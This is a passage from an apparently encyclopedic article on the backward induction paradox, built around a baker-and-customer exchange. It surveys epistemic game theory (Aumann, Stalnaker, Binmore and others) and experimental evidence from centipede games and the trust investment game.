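The British game theorist Ken Binmore raised the objection in 1987. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, he explains that a rational player stays on the predicted path because of what he thinks would happen if he left it. But leaving it would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore that evidence of irrationality when planning their response. A model of the game therefore has to include irrational players as well as rational ones. Mary keeps her money because she thinks paying would not get her a second loaf, but whether she is right depends on what Peter would conclude from the payment.

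Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden made a similar case in 1989 about the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players may believe at the start that both are rational, but they are not entitled to assume that this belief will last whatever they do. Either could cooperate in the first round to signal that he is willing to keep cooperating, and they might then copy each other's moves for a while.

*Decision-making and the backward induction argument* answers Pettit and Sugden by weakening the assumption about what the players believe. They need not believe that they will be rational in later rounds, as long as they do not believe that they will be irrational. A decision justifies a presumption that the person will carry it out, but others can withdraw that presumption if they get evidence against it. Under this assumption, two initially rational players would decide to defect in every round. The weaker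 assumption is easier to accept, but if Mary has decided never to pay and then pays, Peter has evidence that could make him withdraw the presumption.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and the economist Philip Reny made the stronger claim that the usual assumptions can contradict each other during play. Suppose it is still common knowledge that both players are rational after Mary has paid for the first loaf. Then Peter knows that she would not pay for a second loaf, so he would not give her one. Mary knew this when she paid, so she knew that paying would bring her 1 instead of 2, and a rational player would not have paid. Rationality therefore cannot still be common knowledge after her payment. A theory that assumes it is cannot determine what Peter should do, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises.

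There is no contradiction at the start of the game. Peter keeps his loaf, Mary never gets the chance to pay, and everyone's beliefs are correct. Critics who call the assumptions "quite implausible, if not incoherent", in the words of *Backward induction in games*, may therefore mean different things. In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul distinguish critics such as Bicchieri, who find common knowledge of rationality problematic or inconsistent, from critics such as Binmore, who find the models incomplete because they leave open what players would think after a surprise. Giving up common knowledge at points the players didn't expect to reach removes the contradiction, but Peter still needs some belief to replace it.

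Bicchieri's remedy was to assume less. *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* shows that the solution does not need common knowledge of rationality. In the two-loaf exchange, the players need to know the following:

1. At the last move, Mary needs to know only her own preferences.
2. Before giving her the second loaf, Peter needs to know that she is rational.
3. When she has the first loaf, Mary needs to know that Peter is rational and that he knows she is.
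4. At the start, Peter needs to know that Mary is rational and that she knows what step 3 requires.

Suppose a different baker served Mary only at the second step and knew only that she was rational. He could explain her earlier payment without contradiction, because she might not have realised that he knew she was rational, and might have hoped that he would trust her. But Peter makes both decisions and needed the longer list at the start, so her payment contradicts something he knew.

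Peter then has to decide which belief to give up. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) lists several options. He might doubt that Mary is rational, that she believes he is rational, or that she believes he believes she is rational. Any of these doubts ends the common belief the standard argument relies on, but only the first can lead him to give her a second loaf. If he decides that she misjudged him, he still expects her to keep her money tomorrow, so he refuses to give her the loaf.

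### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann, an Israeli-American mathematician, defended backward induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), which proves that if rationality is common knowledge among the players in a game of perfect information, they reach the backward-induction outcome.

*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains the model behind it. The model has a set of possible *states*, each of which specifies a strategy for every player. A player cannot always tell which state is actual. She *knows* something if it is true in every state she cannot tell apart from the actual one, so whatever she knows is true. She always knows her own strategy. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

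To define rationality, let *s* be the players' strategies and *v* a point at which player *i* moves. Let *h*ᵢᵛ(*s*) be the payoff she would get if play began at *v* and everyone followed *s* from there. She is rational if, for every such *v* and every other strategy *t*ᵢ, it is not the case that

she knows that *h*ᵢᵛ(*t*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) > *h*ᵢᵛ(*s*).

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, uses *substantive rationality* to mean that there is no point in the game at which a player knows that some other strategy would serve her better from there on. This includes points that she knows play will not reach.

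In the two-loaf exchange, the proof adds what each player knows to the usual steps of backward induction:

1. With the second loaf in her hands, Mary would do better to keep her money. She knows this, so in every state in which she is rational, her strategy at that point is to keep it.
2. If rationality is common knowledge, Peter knows that Mary's strategy is to keep her money then. He therefore knows that he would lose by giving the second loaf, so his strategy is to refuse.
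3. Mary knows this too, because whatever is common knowledge is also known to be common knowledge. Paying for the first loaf would therefore gain her nothing, so her strategy is not to pay.
4. Peter knows that, so he does not give her the first loaf.

The players have all of this knowledge before the first move. In step 2, what Peter knows at the start, when he expects to sell nothing, determines what he would do if Mary paid. He learns nothing from her payment. The proof avoids the contradiction because it never assumes that rationality would remain common knowledge after a payment.

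### Two readings of "if Mary had paid"

Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* describes a discussion in which Aumann stated the theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward-induction solution, and the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker then stated the theorem that it does not. The two men appeared to be using the same definitions, and both theorems were correct.

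Stalnaker thought that the case for backward induction rested on confusing two kinds of independence, causal and evidential. Moves are *causally* independent if one does not bring about or prevent the other. Mary's payment today leaves her free to keep her money tomorrow, but it may still be *evidence* of what she will do, just as a clean driving record is evidence of how someone will drive next year. The rules of a game can guarantee causal independence, but they do not determine what a player may infer from another's conduct.

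Epistemic independence rules out such inferences. Stalnaker used the term for beliefs about different people, meaning that an observer learns nothing from one player's move about what another player will do. Backward induction also needs the assumption to hold within one person, so that Peter learns nothing from Mary's first payment about whether she will make a second. Independence within one person is much harder to defend, because people usually judge what someone will do by what she has done.

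An example of the kind Stalnaker used involves two players, Ann and Bob, with no conflict of interest at all:

```
Ann stops ....................... (2, 2)
Ann passes, then Bob stops ...... (1, 1)
Bob passes, then Ann stops ...... (0, 0)
Ann passes ...................... (3, 3)
```

By backward induction, both players pass throughout and get 3 each. But suppose Bob expects Ann to stop at once. If she passed instead, he would doubt her judgement and think she might well stop at the end, leaving him with 0, so he would stop and take 1. Ann knows this, so she stops immediately and gets 2. Each would make the best choice at every point, given what they would believe there, and at the start each knows that the other is rational. They still miss the backward-induction outcome, and the 3 each would have received, because Bob would treat an unexpected pass as a reason to doubt Ann's judgement.

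In 2001, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern explained the disagreement with a formal model. To judge whether Peter would act rationally if Mary had paid, Halpern took, from the states in which she has paid, the one most like the actual state. Everyone's plans for the rest of the game are unchanged in that state, but their beliefs may differ. On Aumann's reading, Peter considers possible only the continuations he considered possible at the start. On Stalnaker's reading, the surprise can lead him to consider others possible, including one in which Mary pays again. Aumann's theorem holds if the model includes Aumann's restriction on beliefs, and Stalnaker's holds if it does not.

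In the published version of his reply, Binmore (1997) argues that the right reading for a particular baker depends on context that the formal models leave out. Peter has probably learned something about tomorrow if Mary counted out the exact price and put it in his hand, but he has learned nothing if the coin fell out of her purse without her noticing.

### Arguing without hypothetical choices

In 1998 Aumann showed that the backward-induction result for the centipede game does not need the disputed assumption. He replaced substantive rationality with *material* rationality, which requires a player to choose well only at points that play actually reaches. Common knowledge of material rationality does not generally lead to the backward-induction outcome, but it does in the centipede game, and the same argument works for the two loaves.

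Suppose rationality in this weaker sense is common knowledge at the start, and suppose the latest point that play could reach is Peter's decision about the second loaf. When Mary has the first loaf, she then knows that paying will not get her another. She would do better to keep her money, so play cannot reach Peter's second decision. The latest point cannot be Mary's first or second decision either. Peter would know that she would not pay, so he would not give her the loaf. The only point left is the start of the game.

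This argument requires the players to use whatever they have learned by the time they choose. Aumann shows why with an example of three states. In bakery terms, Mary already has the first loaf:

| State | Mary, with the first loaf | Peter, if she pays | Mary, if she gets a second loaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pays | gives | keeps her money |
| 2 | keeps her money | would give | would pay |
| 3 | keeps her money | would refuse | would pay |

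Beforehand, Peter cannot tell state 1 from state 2, and Mary cannot tell state 2 from state 3. In state 1 she pays, gets a second loaf and does not pay again. If we judge Peter by what he knew beforehand, he has not been irrational, because giving the loaf would have been the better policy in state 2. But Mary pays only in state 1, so once she has paid, Peter knows that he is in state 1 and that she will cheat him. Giving her the second loaf is then a mistake, and it counts as one under Aumann's 1998 definition.

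Aumann thought the claim that backward induction undermines itself was unsound, but this proof does not depend on whether he was right. Stalnaker's objection therefore does not change the prediction for the two loaves, as long as the players have common *knowledge*.

Binmore accepts that conclusions of this kind follow from their premises but doubts that the premises describe rational choice. Aumann insisted that his 1995 theorem had no implications for what players would do off the predicted path. Binmore replies that the theorem then cannot show whether staying on the path is rational, because judging an action means considering what would have happened otherwise. Peter should keep his loaf only if he thinks Mary is unlikely enough to pay. Binmore therefore thinks that a proof that leaves out this belief must contain a conceptual mistake.

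Binmore prefers another Nash equilibrium of the three-move centipede game, in which the first player stops for certain and the second would pass with probability one third. That probability makes stopping and passing equally good for the first player, so rationality does not require that player to stop. In the corresponding case of the two-loaf exchange, Mary would pay for the first loaf with probability one half. Binmore concludes that there need be no sharp break between perfect common knowledge of rationality and a slightly weaker condition, and that game theorists should not use such a break to dismiss experiments in which people do not stop.

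### Belief instead of knowledge

Knowledge in Aumann's model is always true, but real people have beliefs, which can be wrong even when they are firm. Asheim and Brunnschweiler therefore assume common belief that players are rational and *cautious*. A cautious player never treats any of the other player's strategies as impossible, even if they give it a probability of zero.

To allow for this, they describe a player's beliefs as a ranked list of hypotheses. Mary relies on the first as long as it fits what she sees. If Peter does something that had zero probability under that hypothesis, she moves on to the next. Under these assumptions, the strategies players might use are those that survive a procedure named after Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg. The first round removes every weakly dominated strategy, and later rounds remove every *strictly* dominated one, meaning that some alternative does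 better against everything the other player might still do.

The two-loaf exchange has three plans for each player:

| | Mary never pays | Mary pays once | Mary pays twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peter gives nothing** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Peter gives one loaf** | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Peter gives a second if paid** | −1, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Paying twice is never better for Mary than paying once, and it is worse if Peter gives a second loaf, so the first round removes it. Peter then gets −1 or 0 from the bottom row. He could do better by tossing a coin to choose between the other two rows, which would give him −½ or ½ on average, so the second round removes the bottom row.

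No other plans are ruled out. Peter may give nothing because he expects Mary not to pay, or give one loaf because he expects her to pay once. Mary may plan to pay once even though she is certain that he will give nothing. If he surprises her with a loaf, she may then believe that he would give a second one too, and if she believes that, she should pay for the first.

Common belief in rationality and caution is therefore compatible with no sale, with a loaf that Mary takes without paying, and with one honest sale. Peter never gives her a second loaf. If he rationally gave the first, he must have thought her reasonably likely to pay for it, so her payment does not surprise him and he has no reason to stop thinking her rational. He keeps his payoff of 1 and stops selling. Mary can be wrong about Peter, but she cannot trick him into giving a second loaf by paying for the first, as the paradox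 first suggested she could.

### Expecting rational choices from now on

Peter's difficulty comes from believing that everything Mary does is rational, including the payment he has just seen. The game theorist Andrés Perea proposed a weaker condition. *A doxastic behavioral characterization of generalized backward induction* (Bonanno, 2014) describes it as *common belief in future rationality*. Players are rational, always believe that the others will choose rationally now and later, believe that the others believe the same, and so on. They don't have to believe that past choices were rational, so Mary's payment doesn't contradict Peter's beliefs. He can conclude that she made a mistake and still expect her to keep her money tomorrow, so he refuses.

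Alexandru Baltag, Sonja Smets and Jonathan Zvesper developed a similar idea in *Keep "hoping" for rationality* (2009). They treat rationality as a property of the choices a player still has to make, and each move as news that everyone learns. A *stable* belief is one that a player would keep whatever moves were made. They prove that if the players are rational, and it is common knowledge that everyone stably believes this, play leads to the backward-induction outcome. Peter can learn that Mary has just acted irrationally and still consistently believe that she is rational, because that belief is only about the choices she has yet to make.

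Bonanno's model leaves out hypothetical plans and contains only the actions people take and the beliefs they hold when it is their turn. A choice counts as rational unless the player believes that another action would guarantee her more. If players always believe that later choices will be rational, and that later players will believe this too, the game still ends as backward induction predicts.

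These results show that the reasoning is not contradictory, since the players' beliefs are consistent at every point, but they do not resolve Binmore's objection. The conditions require Peter to expect Mary to choose rationally however often she has surprised him, and it is hard to see why a rational baker would have to expect this after a hundred payments. Fourny and colleagues object instead to the assumption that past moves are independent of the present choice.

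Catonini and Penta (2024), in *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction*, find that this kind of reasoning need not treat unexpected moves as mistakes, although many theorists think that it does, as in Selten's 1975 model. Their method, *backwards rationalizability*, removes a strategy if it is not a best response to any belief about how the others will continue, and it does not restrict how the player explains the others' past moves. Peter may think that Mary paid by accident or on purpose, provided that he expects her next choice to be sensible. They prove that the method's predictions from any point in a game are the same as if the game had started at that point.

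The method also covers players who do not know each other's payoffs, and after a surprise it lets them draw any conclusion about those payoffs. If Peter thinks that Mary might prefer paying to cheating, he can take her payment as a sign that she does, and give her the second loaf. She would be choosing rationally both times, given payoffs that he had not been sure of. *An abstract approach to reasoning about games with mistaken and changing beliefs* (Löwe and Pacuit, 2008) gives a procedure for such cases, intended for artificial agents such as characters in a computer game. At each turn the player repeats backward induction with her current beliefs about what the others want. The result is the ordinary solution if those beliefs are correct and never change, but if Peter changes his mind about Mary after the first payment, he can end up giving her the second loaf.

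Peter could also look for a good reason for the payment. Theorists call this *forward induction*, and it does not help Mary. If she is rational and has her usual payoffs, her only reason to pay for the first loaf is to get a second one and keep it without paying. Peter would see this and refuse to give her the second loaf, so a rational Mary would not pay for the first, and Peter would not give her that one. Asheim and Brunnschweiler note that one well-known form of this reasoning leads to the backward-induction outcome in every game of perfect information without relevant ties, however often each player moves.

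*Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) compares the two approaches in a game where the second player cannot see everything the first has done. The first player plans to stay out, and to choose R if she does enter. She then enters. A test based only on the shape of the tree suggests that she entered by mistake but followed the rest of her plan and chose R. Forward induction also considers what she had to gain. It suggests that she chose L, because entering and choosing R is strictly dominated, while entering and choosing L is not. In the bakery, both approaches lead Peter to expect that Mary will not pay for the second loaf. He expects otherwise only if he comes to doubt her rationality or her payoffs.

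### When each player moves once

The paradox arises only if a player can surprise another player and then move again. Suppose Mary has the first loaf, and her sister, who shares her payoffs, will make the next day's purchase. Mary, Peter and the sister now have one decision each. If Mary pays, Peter may be surprised, but he has to predict the behaviour of the sister, who hasn't done anything yet.

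Asheim and Brunnschweiler add to the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure the requirement that a player's beliefs about different opponents be independent. They prove that only the backward-induction strategies survive in such games if each player moves only once and there are no relevant ties. If a player moves more than once, other outcomes may survive, as they do in the two-loaf exchange.

The independence requirement matters when there are three or more players. Without it, Peter might take Mary's payment as a sign that her whole family is honest, and so sell to her sister. Asheim and Brunnschweiler show that the outcome can then differ from the predicted one even though nobody moves twice. They leave it to experiments to determine whether people judge one person by another's behavior in this way.

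The published version of *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* extends the point to games in which a player moves only once on each path. That includes Hume's farmers, since the second farmer could face either of two decisions but will face only one.

The baker's exchange with a single loaf has two players who move once each, so the procedure needs only two rounds. The first removes Mary's plan to pay and the second removes Peter's gift, as in the earlier table of strategies. This requires Mary to be rational and cautious, and Peter to be rational and to believe that she is both. It does not require common knowledge. Mary has no later move with which to exploit a surprise, so the backward induction paradox does not undermine the prediction for one loaf.

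The prediction depends on what rationality means for a player who expects never to move. Suppose Mary is certain that Peter will give her nothing. A plan to pay is then a best response to her belief, because she expects never to carry it out. Peter could therefore believe that she is rational, expect her to pay and give her the loaf. For this reason, *rationalizability*, the standard method for finding the choices consistent with common knowledge of rationality in a table of strategies, allows all four strategies in the baker's exchange. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) derives rationalizability in two-player games from a condition called inheritance instead of common knowledge, but the set of permitted choices is the same. To rule out the gift, Peter has to believe that Mary would choose well if she held a loaf, even if she is sure that she never will. Her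 caution guarantees this, and so does Aumann's substantive rationality.

A sufficiently cautious baker needs no belief about Mary's rationality to keep his loaf. Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, study a player who knows too little about his opponent to predict her and therefore compares the worst result that could follow from each action. If Peter reasons this way, he keeps his loaf, like the cautious baker in Seven's theory. The opponent in their model can change the player's mind by truthfully revealing moves she has committed to. If Mary revealed a commitment to pay, the worst result of giving would rise to 1 and Peter would give. For two loaves she would need two such commitments. This agrees with their general result that a player with *n* moves in a sequence of alternating two-way choices needs at most *n* disclosures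 to bring about any outcome she can induce. In the bare exchange Mary cannot make commitments, so she has none to reveal.

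## Experiments with long sequences of moves (1992–2026)

Theorists disagree about what a player should conclude from an unexpected pass. Experimenters have measured how often people pass when they play the centipede game for money. Backward induction predicts that the first player stops at once.

### Games played by students

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, tested versions with four and six moves. At the first move, a player could take 40 cents and leave the other 10, or pass. Each pass doubled both shares and gave the other player the chance to take the larger one. If both players passed every time in the six-move version, the first player got $25.60 and the second $6.40.

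The first player stopped immediately in only 37 of 662 games, as Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola report in *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (2016). Players continued to the end in 23 games, and most of the others stopped in the middle or later. Players' behaviour changed little as they repeated the game.

These players may have been generous, since a pass costs little and can bring the other player a lot. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996), in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, removed this motive by keeping the total the same throughout. The first player could end the game with equal shares, and stopping later made the shares unequal. Passing therefore couldn't increase the total, and a player who wanted equal shares had a reason to stop at once. Even so, fewer than half of the pairs played as predicted at first, though they came closer with practice.

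Iriberri and colleagues later gave both games to the same 151 people. Among first players, 4% planned to stop at their first chance in the growing game and 22% in the constant one. Among second players, the figures were 19% and 64%. People pass much less when passing creates no gain, but many still pass, so generosity cannot be their only reason.

Experience seems to move people towards the prediction, though how quickly varies between studies. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) reports that when people played ten rounds with changing partners, passing broke down somewhat faster than in the original. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found a similar pattern in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end. Experienced players cooperate until some late round, as long as the other player does, and then stop.

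Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016) reviewed the centipede experiments and concluded that people pass often except under extreme conditions. Two of the strongest influences are how much passing adds to the total and how much a player risks by passing. The number of players and whether individuals or groups decide also matter.

### Two studies of chess players

Expert chess players are used to working out long lines of moves, so they might find backward induction easier than students do. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked players play the six-move game at tournaments for ten times McKelvey and Palfrey's payoffs. The first player could take $4 and leave $1 for the second, and if nobody stopped, they got $256 and $64.

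The first player stopped at once in 69% of the 211 games. *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), an online statistics lesson by causal-methods, breaks these games down by the players' chess titles. All 26 Grandmasters who moved first stopped at once, as did 22 of the 29 International Masters, who hold the next title down. Among students, 7.5% of first players stopped at once.

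In a laboratory experiment, Palacios-Huerta and Volij also varied who played whom. Chess players paired with each other soon settled on ending the game at the first move, but students paired with each other did not. Games between students and chess players ended at the first move ten times as often as games between students. Play therefore seems to depend on what players expect of each other as well as on how well they reason.

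Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, repeated the tournament experiment with the same payoffs at two American tournaments in 2008. Their players behaved like ordinary students:

| Move | Games that reached it | Share of players who stopped there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 4% |
| 2 | 98 | 10% |
| 3 | 88 | 19% |
| 4 | 71 | 35% |
| 5 | 46 | 59% |
| 6 | 19 | 63% |

None of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first stopped at once. First players who passed earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they could have taken.

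The two studies had almost the same design, so it is unclear why their results differ. The American players also played other games with the same partner, but this cannot be the cause, because only 1.9% of first players stopped at once when the centipede game came first. Levitt and colleagues suggest that their players saw the game as cooperative, since tournament players often agree on draws or on how to split prize money. One Grandmaster said he would continue because the other man was his friend. But Palacios-Huerta and Volij's subjects were also tournament players, so this custom explains the American result better than it explains why the two studies differ.

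The two groups of players may have expected different behavior from their opponents. A first player who passes gets $2 if the second player stops, and can take $16 if the second player passes. Passing is therefore worthwhile if the second player has more than a one-in-seven chance of passing. In the American games, second players passed 90% of the time. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players knew that they were facing other chess players, while the American players probably only guessed that they were. If everyone in a group expects the others to stop, each has a reason to stop.

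The tournament data in the earlier study support this only weakly. In 11 games, an International Master or a Federation Master (a lower title) passed at the first move. The second player stopped in eight of them, leaving the first player with $2, and in the other three the first player then took $16. The first players therefore averaged $5.82, more than the $4 they would have received by stopping immediately. Eleven games are too few to establish that passing was more profitable, but they do not suggest that stopping was better.

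### Reasoning backward when there is a clear winner

Levitt and colleagues also had the same players race to 100. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever makes it exactly 100 wins $10. A player can solve the game by working back from the end. Whoever makes the total 90 wins, because the opponent must raise it to between 91 and 99, which puts 100 within reach. In the same way, a player who makes 80 can go on to make 90, and so on back to 10. The second player can always make 10, so she wins if she plays correctly, without needing to trust her opponent or guess what he believes.

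In 57% of the games, a player brought the total to 10 and then played without a mistake. The players did much worse when they could add any number from 1 to 10. The totals to aim for in that race are 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and players solved only 13% of the games at the total of 1. But three quarters of the players who could still reach 89 late in the game did so. Practice on the easier race helped. Among pairs who had played it before, 29% had solved the harder race by the total of 12, compared with 14% of pairs who had not.

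Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none stopped on the first move. Over the whole game, the fifteen took about one in six of their chances to stop, almost the same rate as players who had shown no skill in the races. So a player who passes may still be able to reason backward.

These results suggest that backward induction is a limited skill. Many people can use it near the end of a game, but fewer can use it ten steps back, and even a Grandmaster can fail at it when the numbers change slightly. Iriberri and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nagel and Tang in which both players chose in advance when they would stop in a 12-move game. These players passed about as much as people who move in turn, which suggests that following a long sequence is not the main difficulty.

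### Four explanations for passing

A four-move game with the chess players' payoffs shows how the main explanations work:

```
A stops ......................... ( 4,  1)
A passes, then B stops .......... ( 2,  8)
B passes, then A stops .......... (16,  4)
A passes, then B stops .......... ( 8, 32)
B passes ........................ (64, 16)
```

The *noisy choice* explanation develops Rosenthal's idea that players make mistakes and allow for each other's. McKelvey and Palfrey's version, *quantal response equilibrium*, makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. In a common form, a player passes with probability

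1/(1 + *e*^(−λ*D*)),

where *D* is how much more she would get on average by passing, and λ measures how precisely she chooses. Take λ = 0.1. At the last move B loses $16 by passing, so he does it 17% of the time. At the third move A gets $16 by stopping and 0.168 × 64 + 0.832 × 8 = $17.40 by passing, so she passes 54% of the time. The same calculation gives 72% for the second move and 70% for the first.

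Other theorists use *level-k thinking*, which assumes that people reason carefully but take only a few steps. A level-0 player chooses at random whether to stop at the first chance, stop at the second, or never stop. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on. Against a level-0 opponent, A gets (2 + 8 + 64)/3 = $24.67 on average if she never stops, $11.33 if she plans to stop at the third move, and $4 if she stops at once. A level-1 player in A's position therefore never stops.

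| Level | A's plan | B's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never stop | stop at move 4 |
| 2 | stop at move 3 | stop at move 4 |
| 3 | stop at move 3 | stop at move 2 |
| 4 | stop at move 1 | stop at move 2 |

A has to take four steps of reasoning before she stops at once.

A player with *limited foresight* looks only a few moves ahead. In one simple model, each player considers her own move and the next one, and values everything later at the average of the remaining endings. At the first move, A values the endings beyond B's choice at $29.33 for herself and $17.33 for him. She therefore expects him to pass instead of taking $8, so she passes. B passes at the second move for a similar reason. At the third move, A can see the end of the game. She realises that B would stop at the fourth, so she takes her $16. If both looked one move further, B would see the end at the second move and stop there.

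The fourth explanation is *belief that some players are generous*, which works like the reputation models for bakers. McKelvey and Palfrey found that they could account for their data by assuming that 5% of people always pass and that players sometimes make errors. Suppose 5% of players in each role always pass and the rest are selfish, wanting only money. At the third move, a selfish A gains by passing if the chance that B is generous is more than one in seven. In equilibrium, selfish Bs pass at the second move just often enough to keep A's estimate of that chance at one in seven, so 35% of all Bs pass there. Passing at the first move then earns A 0.65 × 2 + 0.35 × 16 = $6.90 on average, so every A passes. At each of the last two moves, one in seven of the players who reach it passes.

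| Chance of stopping at a move, if play reaches it | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward induction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy choice, λ = 0.1 | 30% | 28% | 46% | 83% |
| Level-2 players | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Looking one move ahead | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% generous players | 0% | 65% | 86% | 86% |

These payoffs give players a much stronger incentive to pass than the bakery's do. In the two-loaf exchange, the noisy-choice formula does not make passing the more likely action for any value of λ, and Peter would not give the first loaf if only 5% of customers were honest.

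### An experiment that separates the explanations

In the four-move game, level-2 players and players who look one move ahead behave identically. The two games that most experimenters had used also make it hard to tell the explanations apart, because most of them predict stopping in the middle or late in the growing game and early in the constant game.

Iriberri and colleagues therefore designed 16 six-move games for which the explanations often predict different choices. The total grows in eight of them, stays constant in two, shrinks in two, and both rises and falls in the other four. The 151 participants, at a laboratory in Bilbao, chose a plan for each game and learned nothing about anyone else's choices until the end. They earned €17.50 on average.

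Backward induction predicts that everybody stops at the first chance in all 16 games. The share of first players who planned to do so ranged from 3% to 72% across the games. Assuming that each person followed one rule throughout but made errors, the researchers estimated that about 10% followed backward induction, around 60% reasoned in a few steps, and a little under 30% fitted noisy choice.

Limited foresight explained nothing more once the estimates included level-k thinking. Belief in generous players could explain the behavior of at most 11% of people, and they would have had to think that 68% of the others were generous. Generosity itself explained very little. Someone who wants the largest total should never stop in the growing games, but only 12% of choices fitted that rule. When the researchers allowed for milder concern about others, they classified 14% of people as generous or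 averse to inequality, but these people behaved almost exactly like selfish people who use backward induction.

These shares make the fit look closer than it is. In one set of estimates, people classified as level 1 made the predicted choice only about 55% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked at random.

Krockow and colleagues concluded instead from their review that concern for others is the most powerful explanation for passing. Growing games cannot show which explanation is right, because generous players and players who reason only a few steps both tend to pass in them. The 16 games are a better test of a fixed concern for other people's payoffs, but a poor test of the wish to return a favour, because nobody saw an opponent pass before choosing.

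For the same reason, they do not show what people conclude from a surprising move, the issue between Binmore and Aumann. Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016), in *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, studied this with 50 students who played short games against a computer. The students knew that its moves were always the best reply to some plan they might have. The computer often began by giving up a payoff that it would have taken under backward induction. Students tended to respond as though it was aiming for a larger payoff, even when it could get one only if they later made a mistake. But they may just have been judging how much risk the computer would take, so the experiment does not establish that they looked for a reason behind its first move.

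### Passing at the last move

Most passes in these experiments resemble Peter's gift more than Mary's payment, because the player gives something up in the hope of getting more later, and Mary has no later move to hope for. The player may also intend to stop at the next opportunity. Some people may pass because they would rather keep playing. *Reasons for cooperating in repeated interactions* considers this *activity bias* as one of six theories of passing.

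Mary is in the position of the last mover in a centipede game. Level-k thinking, limited foresight and belief in other people's generosity all predict that a selfish player stops at that move. Only a mistake or concern for the other player can explain a pass. The rules that account for most behaviour in the 16 games could therefore lead Peter to give Mary a loaf, but would not lead her to pay for it.

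In Levitt and colleagues' experiment, 19 players reached the last move, and seven of them passed. Each gave up $64 so that the other player would get $256 instead of $32. Two of the 19 had made no mistakes in the races, and both passed. When Iriberri and colleagues used the same kind of game, 41 people chose plans that could take them to the last move, but only three planned to pass there.

Neither result is a good estimate of how many customers would pay. The chess players who reached the last move had seen their opponents pass three times and had passed twice themselves, so they were probably unusually cooperative and may have wanted to return the favour. Passing also gave the other player $3.50 for every dollar given up. When Mary pays, Peter gains only what she hands over, so someone who would pass to increase the total doesn't have that reason to pay for bread.

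Aumann came to limit backward induction to simple games. *King of the Hill* (2016) cites a paper in which he and Arieli hold that such reasoning applies only when each player moves just once. The baker's exchange is such a game, so the prediction that Peter gives nothing could hold there even though people rarely stop immediately in longer games.

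## Experiments and field evidence on single exchanges (1995–2026)

Experiments in which each person moves only once resemble Mary's situation more closely than centipede games do. The best known dates from 1995, and economists have repeated it more than 160 times.

### The investment game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced the *investment game* in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. They placed 32 pairs of University of Minnesota undergraduates in two rooms and gave everyone $10. Each student in the first room could send any part of the $10 to an unknown partner in the second, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The partner then decided how much of the tripled money to return, and the game ended.

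The pairs played only once, and nobody learned who their partner was. The students could not sign a contract or punish anyone. The experiment was *double-blind*, meaning that even the experimenters could not tell which student had made which choice.

Let *x* be the amount sent and *y* the amount returned. The first mover ends with 10 − *x* + *y* dollars and the second mover with 10 + 3*x* − *y*. Once the money has arrived, *x* is fixed, and each dollar the second mover returns costs her a dollar. If she cares only about money, she returns nothing. The first mover foresees this and expects to end with 10 − *x*, which is largest when *x* is 0. He therefore sends nothing, and both end with $10. If he had sent everything and she had returned $20, each would have had $20.

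Only two of the 32 first movers followed the prediction. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, lists what they all sent:

| Amount sent | $0 | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 | $7 | $8 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of first movers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Croson and Buchan (1999) reported in *Gender and Culture* that first movers sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66, 50 cents less than they sent. The amount sent was tripled, so second movers received $15.48 on average. They returned 30% of it, slightly less than the one third that a sender needs to break even.

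Few second movers returned close to the average amount. Of the 28 whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned nothing or $1, and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent. First movers who sent exactly $5 got back an average of $7.17, and those who sent all $10 got back an average of $10.20. These averages imply that the 19 people who sent some other amount got back only about 65 cents for each dollar they sent. Only six people sent $5 and five sent $10, so their better returns may be luck.

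But the prediction treats dollars as payoffs, and a student who returned money may not have had Mary's payoffs. The experiment therefore refutes the combination of backward induction and the assumption that people want only money, but it does not show which of the two is wrong.

### Whether the first movers had thought it through

The students who sent money may not have noticed that their partners had no financial reason to return any. Berg and colleagues gave 28 new pairs a written summary of what the first 32 pairs had done. They thought first movers might send less after seeing that many second movers had kept everything, or send more after noticing that sending $5 or $10 had paid off.

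About half of the new first movers sent $5 or $10, and only three sent nothing. The average amount sent hardly changed, at $5.36. The average amount returned rose to $6.46, so first movers now gained $1.10 on average. The evidence that returns rose is fairly weak, since the increase was significant only at the 10% level.

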